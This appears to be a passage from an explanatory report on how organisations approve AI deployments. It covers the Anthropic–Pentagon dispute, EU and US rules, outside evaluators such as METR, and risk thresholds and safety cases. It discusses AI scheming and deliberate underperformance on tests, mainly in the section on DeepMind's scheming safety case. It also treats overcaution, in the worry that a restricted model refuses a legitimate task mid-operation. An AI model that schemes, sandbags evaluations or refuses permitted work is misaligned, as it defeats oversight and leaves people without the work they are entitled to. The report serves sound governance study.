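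Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each exclusion. He wrote that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, although weapons that do this might one day be critical for defence. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal, because AI can assemble scattered records into a complete picture of anybody's life. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose another supplier.

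The department argued that the military and the law should determine which uses are permitted, and that a private company's rules have no place in the chain of command. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. The department also worried that a model with built-in restrictions might stop working during an operation.

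The two sides may have disagreed less about the two uses themselves than the quarrel suggests. Fortune (2026) noted that the dispute could depend on what each side meant by "autonomous" and "surveillance". Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant. Parnell's denial covers large-scale analysis of such records only if that counts as mass surveillance.

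Engineers can measure how often a model mistakes a school bus for a lorry, so testing could eventually answer the objection that models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons. More testing wouldn't settle the objection to surveillance, which gets stronger as the model improves. An approver who receives a list of excluded uses should ask whether each one is excluded because the model is unreliable, since that is the only kind of reason a better model could remove.

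After the refusal, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws and on 6 March ordered its products removed within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's views. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim". Popular AI explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) that her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic beyond the disputed contract.

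An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

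The case remains open. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former officials from both political parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, DefenseScoop). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it would probably grant the request, based on the court's record in three earlier cases (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

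The Pentagon has confirmed that it no longer uses Claude. The 180 days planned for the removal ended on 2 September, but sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude at the start of October, including in operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the BBC's coverage. A former defence official told the BBC that such systems are not plug-and-play.

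Any buyer can face a smaller version of this conflict. Before approval, the electricity company should compare the developer's list of excluded uses with what its departments want. It should also find out how the developer enforces each exclusion. A contract clause restrains only customers who respect it or fear being caught. Training the model to refuse also restrains other customers, but the model may then refuse a legitimate task at a critical moment, which is what worried the Pentagon.

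### A promise about contact tracing

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing programme, in March 2020. Phones, and later small tokens, recorded which other devices had been nearby, so that health officials could trace people exposed to Covid-19. Ministers assured the public that the data would serve only that purpose. By January 2021 about 78% of residents had joined.

On 4 January 2021, Desmond Tan, minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Singapore's criminal procedure code already gave them power to demand any data. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the programme, said the next day that he had not thought of the code when he gave his assurance. To his knowledge, the police had used the data once, in a murder investigation. In February, Parliament limited such use to seven categories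 of serious crime.

TraceTogether was not an AI system, but the same thing can happen to one. Nobody attacked TraceTogether, altered its software or broke the law. The minister's promise failed because he considered how his own programme would use the data but overlooked who else could lawfully ask for it. The devices deleted their records after 25 days, which limited the damage because the police could never obtain more than 25 days of records, whatever anyone had promised.

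Catching a murderer may have justified the new use, and many people would think it did, but residents had joined on other terms, and Parliament debated the change only after it had happened. An organisation that gradually expands a system's use usually has a good reason for each step. The electricity company's agent starts by answering questions about bills. Then it flags unusually low consumption, which may mean a faulty meter. A manager notices that low consumption can also mean tampering and asks for a weekly list. Six months later, inspectors are visiting homes that the agent picked, although nobody has tested how often it flags honest customers.

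Suppose one household in 200 tampers with its meter, and the agent flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 households, it flags 450 that tampered and 4,975 that did not. If each flag led to an inspection, about 92% of the inspections would disturb innocent people, although the same 5% error rate was harmless when a flag was only a hint about a faulty meter.

The developer's original tests can't reveal this, but the company can watch for it. The approval should list the permitted tasks and everyone who receives the agent's output, and someone should check that list each month against the logs and a sample of conversations. The company should reopen the approval when someone new receives the output, even if the agent's settings haven't changed, because in this example the only change was who read the agent's list. Its lawyers should also review the change, since a new purpose can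 bring new legal duties. Before approval, the company can ask its departments what they would like the agent to do next, and ask its lawyers who could force the company to hand over the logs.

### Is safety a property of the model?

The spies, the fake bill and the meter inspections all involve ordinary abilities that did harm because of facts outside the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether an output is harmful depends on context the model usually lacks. Their main example is a phishing e-mail, which tricks the recipient into opening a malicious link or attachment. The text may be an ordinary business message, and the model that writes it has no information about what the sender will attach. A developer could make this misuse impossible only by stopping the model from writing business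 e-mails.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can misuse. They conclude that the main defences belong elsewhere, for instance in e-mail providers' filters, which can check the link in a message as well as its text. The U.S. AI Safety Institute agrees that misuse risk is "not a function of the model alone". It points out that harm often requires a chain of tasks, and that a model makes only some of them easier.

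The argument is strongest against claims that a model is simply "safe", because a developer can't know that one customer will connect the model to a list of disputed bills and another to a murder inquiry's tip form. It is weaker for content that is dangerous for almost anyone to have, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, which a model can refuse with little context. Refusals also have some value against people who hide their purpose. A cover story takes effort, has to stay consistent, and leaves traces that a monitor can find across many conversations.

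The objection weakens safety claims more than it weakens capability tests. If a test finds that a model can build working exploits, the approver learns that it is worth checking who the users are, though not whether the next one is a spy. Such checks would be wasted effort for a model that could not hack. Likewise, the drug-discovery firm would have had no reason to guard a program that predicted toxicity poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want red-teaming to continue as an early warning, so that people outside the developer can prepare their defences.

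The remaining disagreement is about time, because outside defences work only if somebody builds them before the ability spreads. E-mail filters had decades to mature, but open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones in hacking by only months. Where nobody has yet built an outside defence, refusals or access restrictions may be the only protection for a while, and a developer would be wrong to drop them just because they are imperfect.

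The electricity company can use capability results to decide what to protect. If tests show that the model can infer from a week of meter readings that a family is away, the readings need protection from every party in the table, including the company's own managers. The agent can answer most questions about a bill from the monthly total, so the company can give it that figure and keep the hourly readings in a database that the agent's key doesn't open.

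## Who has to produce this evidence, and what can a buyer obtain?

The electricity company can decide which database its agent's key opens, but it can't test how the model behaves without refusals and filters, because developers don't sell that version to ordinary customers. A hospital, a bank or a ministry is in the same position. Whether any of them sees such evidence depends on who has a legal duty to produce it, whether that duty has taken effect, and what the seller will agree to in a contract.

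### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The *EU AI Act* (2024) assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has somebody develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority in its professional work. The electricity company is probably both the provider and the deployer of the billing agent, because it wrote the agent's instructions and connected its tools, and the Act counts supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service. The developer is the provider of the model. If the company had bought a finished billing agent from a software firm, it would be only a deployer.

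Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify the risks of the intended purpose and estimate those of reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also test the system before release, against metrics suited to the intended purpose. A provider could therefore arguably comply by estimating the risk of misuse from past incidents and expert opinion, without anyone trying to misuse the system, though the MegaSyn episode shows why that would be unwise.

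Deployers have lighter duties than providers. Article 26 requires them to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it presents a serious risk. Article 27 also requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before first use, but only from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Neither article requires a deployer to test what the system could do outside its purpose.

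None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A bank that scores loan applicants has a year left, and a hospital with an AI diagnostic device has 20 months. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A ministry that buys a high-risk system this month could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before the system must comply.

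One rule about capability did take effect on 2 December 2026. The Act now bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any system without adequate safeguards if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes. The maker of a general image editor therefore can't use the editor's intended purpose as a defence. It has to know what else the editor can do and whether the safeguards work.

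### Buyers who become providers

Under Article 25, a buyer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The electricity company could take on these duties by accident. Its billing agent is not high-risk, so for now the company mainly has to help its staff understand AI and make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. But using the agent to rank households by their ability to pay, as some managers wanted, may count as credit scoring, which is a high-risk use. If it does, the company will need its own risk management, technical documentation and tests once the high-risk rules apply.

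Disconnections could raise a similar problem. The amendment's definition of a safety component includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, but not systems that merely assist users or make a service more convenient. An agent that explains bills falls outside the definition. If the company also lets it order disconnections, a mistake could cut the power to somebody's ventilator, so the company's lawyers should check the classification again.

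A company in this position needs evidence that only the original provider has, so the European Union requires the original provider to hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. Refusing can lead to a fine. However, the duty does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The developer's terms forbid the household ranking, so the developer would probably argue that this exception applies. The company could then have all the provider's duties but no right to the evidence it needs to fulfil them.

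A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. This helps a buyer whose supplier wants the business, but a supplier that dislikes the new use can decline to sell. A buyer should look for such a clause before a department starts planning around the new use.

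### Developers of the most capable models

Article 55 is the part of the Act that most clearly requires testing beyond an intended use. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and reduce the large-scale risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

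The Code of Practice turns these broad duties into procedures, such as its minimum requirements for elicitation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may follow it or show in another way that they comply with the Act. The Commission has to publish its assessment of whether the Code covers the legal duties. Developers that sign the Code make a promise the Commission can check, but signing is neither proof of compliance nor necessary for it.

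Most of the resulting evidence goes to the Commission's AI Office, and buyers get less. Under the Code's transparency chapter, a company that builds a system on a model can ask for the model's documentation and should receive it within 14 days, unless there is a legitimate reason for delay. The electricity company probably qualifies because it built its own agent. The standard documentation form covers the model's version, approved uses, technical dependencies, training data and energy use. It doesn't cover the results of dangerous-capability tests, so the electricity company has to look for those in the developer's published reports or ask for them separately.

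### Rules in the United States

NIST is revising its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Binding federal rules mostly concern the government's own use of AI. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21, sets rules for how agencies manage "high-impact" AI. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* lists testing before deployment, continued monitoring and human oversight among the minimum practices. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they complied, and they must disclose any waivers.

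Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* explains that these tests should simulate expected real-world outcomes, so they concern the planned use. The memorandum does cover agencies without access to the model. They must test another way, such as by sending queries to the service and observing the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. The second method works only if the vendor reports honestly.

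The evidence required depends largely on whether a system counts as high-impact. In healthcare, the memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it affects diagnosis, treatment or the allocation of publicly insured care. The status of hiring tools is less clear. The government's personnel office advised in August that AI tools supporting the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). In the EU, a tool that evaluates job applicants would normally be high-risk, so the same product could come with very different evidence there than in the US.

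Two state laws require developers to disclose and follow their own methods of assessing risk, but neither prescribes a particular test. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of those assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Buyers can read the published documents, and the penalties give developers some financial reason not to lie in them.

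On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, have an external auditor or evaluator assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, so it extends beyond any intended use. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements and sets no penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment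 in itself.

The US government also tests the cyber abilities of some models before release, with the developers' consent. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported in August that officials were preparing to include powerful open-weight models. Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) reports that many details of the process are confidential. A buyer may hear that the government tested a model without learning what the testers tried or found.

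| Rule | Who has to act | Date | Does it require tests beyond the intended use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems, including buyers who become providers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Not clearly; it requires an estimate of the risks of foreseeable misuse |
| AI Act, Articles 26 and 27 | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates | No; oversight and logs, and for some an impact assessment |
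| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| NIST framework | Nobody | 2023 | No; it recommends considering such risks |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | April 2025 | No; tests simulate the planned use |
| SB 53 | The largest developers | 1 January 2026 | No; they must publish their own methods and results |
| RAISE Act | The largest developers | 1 January 2027 | No; similar to SB 53 |
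| White House accord | Six signatories | 29 September 2026 | It calls for monitoring of capabilities, without a penalty |

The table lists only one binding duty to test beyond an intended use, and it falls on the developers of the most capable models. These developers don't know what their customers will connect the models to. The customers do know but have no such duty, so a buyer that wants evidence about a model together with what it's connected to has to arrange it voluntarily.

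### Evidence a buyer can produce

A buyer knows its own permissions, customers and staff better than any developer does. It can list what the system's credentials give access to, build the dependency map, work backwards from serious harms, and run agent tasks in a sealed copy. A hospital can ask nurses to try to get an appointment assistant to give medical advice. A bank can check whether a loan assistant will reveal another applicant's file, and a ministry can have an official pose as a citizen asking about a neighbour.

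All these tests use a paid service with the model's safeguards on. Suppose the hospital's nurses try 300 times to get a dose recommendation and never succeed. The refusals may come from the model's training or from a filter on the developer's computers, and the hospital usually can't tell which. If a filter caused them, the developer could loosen it overnight without changing the model's version number, perhaps because it was blocking too many legitimate questions. The hospital's result is still useful, but it describes the service only as it was during the test.

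A buyer should also get the developer's written permission before the first attempt to work around safeguards. Developers' terms often forbid customers to do this, and a red team's activity looks much like an attacker's. The developer might suspend the account during the test or, worse, after the system has gone live on the same account.

### Evidence to put in the contract

Other evidence exists but belongs to the developer, so the buyer has to ask for it before signing, while the developer still wants the sale. The following items cover most of what this kind of approval needs:

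- The system card for the exact version on offer, with the tools, token limits, number of attempts and state of the safeguards behind each capability score.
- Reports by outside evaluators, with a statement of what the developer removed and whether it affected the conclusions.
- Known limitations and failure modes, with updates when the developer finds new ones.
- Advance notice of a new model version, a change to the filters, a new subcontractor or a move to another data centre.
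- Prompt notice of serious incidents involving the model, including incidents during the developer's own tests.
- Permission to attack the buyer's own system, and a contact who can lift a suspension.

The European Union's amendment names limitations, failure modes and access for testing, so its wording is useful for the third item. A buyer can copy those phrases into a contract now instead of waiting for 2027, including for uses that will never be high-risk. The item on incidents matters because outsiders often don't notice them, as with the false murder tip in Philadelphia.

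A large bank may get all six. A company with an ordinary subscription will usually have to accept standard terms, which the developer can change. The company can join with other buyers, as the 30 electricity companies in the trade association could, or buy through a reseller with more bargaining power. If the developer still refuses, the approver should record exactly what is missing, so the next person knows, for example, that the developer would not say how it tested the model with payment tools.

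### What the buyer has to take on trust

No contract lets an ordinary buyer confirm how well the developer guards the weights, what the model did without its safeguards, or whether it underperformed during tests. Even with a full report, the buyer has to trust the people who wrote it. Penalties for false statements give developers a reason to be honest, and an outside evaluator may have looked at the same data, but neither protects the buyer if the developer and the evaluator make the same honest mistake.

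A buyer can reduce how much it relies on these claims. The electricity company has to trust the developer's figures on resistance to hidden instructions, but if those figures are wrong, the 50-euro stop still limits the loss on each bill. It also has to trust the developer's promise to delete customers' messages after 30 days. Nothing in the company's software limits the damage if the developer breaks that promise, so the company should remove names and account numbers from the messages before sending them.

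Here is how the company might sort its main questions.

| Question | Evidence | How the company gets it | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a customer obtain more than 50 euros on one bill? | Tests of the refund stop at 49, 50 and 51 euros | Its own engineers | Whether the next software update will break it |
| Can an impostor obtain an address? | Attempts by a red team with invented customers | Its own staff and an outside specialist | What a cleverer impostor would try |
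| Which model is answering? | A dated version name and advance notice of changes | Contract, checked by the 200 daily questions | Whether the weights are those the developer tested |
| What could the model do with e-mail and payment tools? | The system card and the developer's tests with such tools | Contract or published report | Whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Could somebody steal the model? | The developer's security claims, perhaps an outside audit | Mostly trust | Almost everything |
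| Does the model hide abilities during tests? | The developer's argument and outside reviews | Trust | Whether the reviewers would have noticed |

The rows that the company can check itself cover its most likely losses. The last two rows concern harms that would mostly fall on other people, such as the victims of somebody using a stolen copy. A single customer can do little about those harms except prefer suppliers that submit to outside scrutiny, so the quality of that scrutiny matters.

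### Outside evaluators at the developers

Outside evaluation of advanced models has changed quickly. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reported that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. But for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

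In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

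The first results show the value and the limits of this access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An outsider reading only Anthropic's report would have had trouble reaching the second conclusion.

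The same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose this and describe the important redactions, so readers know roughly where the gaps are but can't weigh the missing evidence themselves. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers are relying on METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

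The EU Code puts outside evaluators in a somewhat stronger position. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models for monitoring after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless they provide access to an equally safe model. They must publish how they choose evaluators and may not retaliate against those who test and publish in good faith. Evaluators can normally publish within 30 business days. The Code also calls for an independent evaluation before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter because few organisations have the necessary skills.

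### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR relies on donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so its finances are not precarious.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Under the standards for financial auditors, Gyges argues, METR would probably have to withdraw. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors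 who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

The objection about authority is correct, and the White House accord doesn't change that because it is also voluntary. The objection about independence is harder to judge, because METR has repeatedly disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would probably not have published that criticism. Friendships could still influence which questions evaluators think of asking, and a published report wouldn't reveal that influence.

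In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" at best. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on alignment tests, outsiders can hardly tell whether its training merely taught it to pass them. Cotra considers companies' safety claims too vague to verify cleanly, so she would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then check the reasoning, and buyers could tell a thorough evaluator from a lenient one.

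METR's November report fell short of that ideal within six weeks of her essay because of the need to protect trade secrets, which she had anticipated. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' report that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second team can't repeat a test, a buyer has to rely on the first team's reputation.

Even an excellent report from METR would leave most of the electricity company's questions unanswered, because METR studies whether models might escape control or speed up AI research. Nobody at Anthropic's offices will test the company's refund agent either, but the company can hire a security firm to attack the agent for a week. The firm should have had no part in building the system, be paid the same whatever it finds, and report directly to the managers who decide on the approval.

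## How does the evidence become a yes, a no or a conditional yes?

The security firm will give the electricity company's managers a list of attacks, some of which worked. Before reading it, the managers should write down how they will decide whether to approve the billing agent. Once a company has built a system and announced a launch date, almost any result can look good enough.

### Estimates, thresholds and arguments

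A *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, and approvers often multiply the two to get an expected loss. Suppose the company accepts an expected loss of up to 10,000 euros a year from each danger. It thinks customers will trick the agent out of 50 euros about 100 times a year, which would cost 5,000 euros. It also estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its whole customer database will leak, which would cost 5 million euros. The expected loss is again 5,000 euros, so both dangers are within the limit.

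The company can check the first figure against its accounts every month. But nobody has counted leaks from agents like this one, and the chance of a leak could just as well be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The expected loss would then be 50,000 euros or 500 euros, so the decision depends on a guess about that chance.

Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) raised this problem in comments on the first draft of the US guidance on misuse. They consider estimates of the risk from advanced models too unreliable to base release decisions on. Testers can measure a model's abilities more reliably, so the researchers recommend *capability thresholds*. A developer whose model has reached a threshold may go ahead only with adequate safeguards. They also define a *red line*, an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

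However, a capability level means little until someone connects it to harm. A developer might set its threshold at solving 60% of a set of hacking exercises. That figure is no better founded than 40% or 80% unless someone has worked out who would gain from such a model, what they would attack and how much damage would follow. Schuett and colleagues accept this and call risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. They would use risk thresholds mainly to choose the capability thresholds, and also as one input to the final decision. This still involves guesswork, but months before a release, when no launch depends on the answer and outsiders have time to object.

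A *safety case* is a written argument that connects the results to the decision. It consists of a claim, reasons for believing it and evidence for each reason. The electricity company might claim that no customer can get more than 50 euros back on one month's bill through the agent. The reason would be that all refunds pass through the payment software, which adds them up, and the evidence would be the code and the tests at 49, 50 and 51 euros.

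Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, facts that would make the argument fail. A bookkeeper might point out that the company reissues a corrected bill under a new number and the total then starts again at zero. A customer whose bill needed two corrections could collect 150 euros. The claim would then be false, even though the code works and every test passed. Reviewers using only a threshold would not have found this, because nobody would have had to explain why passing the tests was enough.

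### Tiers and a safety margin

The EU's Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) uses capability thresholds, which it calls tiers. For each of the four risks that every developer must assess, the Code calls for measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

Under Measure 4.1, the developer applies these tiers with a safety margin that allows for three uncertainties: the model may become more capable after the test, the test may have been inaccurate (for instance, because of under-elicitation), and people may get around the safeguards or switch them off.

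The Code gives no formula for the margin, so here is an invented example. A tier begins at a score of 60, and a model scores 48. With similar models, better elicitation later raised scores by up to 8 points, and improvements after release raised them by up to 5 more. This model could reach 61, so the developer should treat it as having reached the tier. Safeguards need a separate calculation. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests in tests may stop only 95% once attackers have studied it, which lets five times as many through. The developer should ask whether the risk would still be acceptable at that rate.

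Measure 4.2 allows a developer to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the developer must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks. Measure 7.2 requires a written justification that includes the safety margins, how the developer reached its decision, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Any approver can also require a list of such conditions, which are much easier to name honestly before a launch than after something has gone wrong.

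Developers still set their own tiers and decide what is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with American aviation, where the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The paper found that some AI companies stop a release when a threshold is reached, while others bring in stricter safeguards. Companies often leave out the safety margin.

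The companies' policies also rarely explain how to combine risks, although the Code requires the overall risk to be acceptable as well as each separate one. If a developer accepts ten independent risks, each with a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. Real risks are harder to combine because a cyberattack and a loss of public trust have no obvious common unit.

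### A safety case under review

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. The company argued that a model could do this only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

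Six outside reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praise its clear structure and the company's decision to publish the tests. But they could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a piece of research. It should be judged more strictly if it informed that decision, because some questions that a research paper may leave open have to be settled before a model is released.

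The reviewers also had to define "severe harm" themselves, because Google DeepMind had not. Their definition included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They could not find out whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by one research team or by all of Google's employees, who number about 185,000.

The argument assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers found two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents, but they refute the assumption because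 a model with permission to release such an update could do the same damage on purpose without hiding for long.

Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks. They found only weak support for the claim about real deployment, partly because nobody had ruled out deliberate underperformance by the model. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and saw only what it had published, so some of the missing analysis may exist. They add that the gaps reflect the state of the field.

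Safety engineers have a more basic objection to AI safety cases. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers in such industries start writing them when design begins. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that researchers on AI safety cases mostly describe arguments that a developer assembles after finishing the model. Such an argument amounts to reporting that the developer looked for problems and found none. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues warn that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision somebody has already made.

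Developers can't fully copy the engine makers' approach, because nobody can design a large model's abilities part by part. But during training they can record decisions that affect safety, such as what text they left out and why. Ziosi and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that safety cases suit mature technology, and that a well-written argument may create a false sense of safety where the dangers are numerous and poorly understood.

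These criticisms matter less for the electricity company's refund limit, because the danger is easy to describe, the relevant code is short, and the company can write the argument while it is still designing the payment connection. A claim that a model will not scheme has none of these advantages. This kind of document can therefore justify a yes on the refund limit, but should only inform the discussion about scheming.

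### What the developers have promised

Twelve AI companies had published policies on catastrophic risk by 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored them against 65 criteria, many of which come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies did relatively well on protocols for go/no-go decisions, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50% and six of those scored 75%. They did much worse on ownership of risk, where nine scored 25% or below. Many policies therefore describe how the company will make a decision but don't make anyone clearly responsible for the risk.

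| Criterion (2025 policies) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 75% | At least 50% |
| Named owners of risk | 50% | 25% or less | 25% or less |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| People whose job is to challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
| Risk governance overall | 49% | 35% | 12% |

The scores measure what the companies wrote down, and a company might act more or less carefully than its policy requires. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many reserved the right to act "as appropriate", which makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken its commitments.

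OpenAI's policy had two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Staff wrote one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and a Safety Advisory Group reviewed both and made recommendations. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory structure because of this group, the highest score on that criterion, although its leadership could also make decisions without the group.

Google DeepMind's policy set "critical capability levels" for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, with lower alert thresholds. If a model stayed below an alert threshold, the company assumed that any model it developed before the next regular test would stay below the critical level. When models improve quickly, the alert threshold therefore needs to be well below the critical level. The policy listed safeguards that the company's response to misuse "may include", so a reader could not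 tell which ones it would use.

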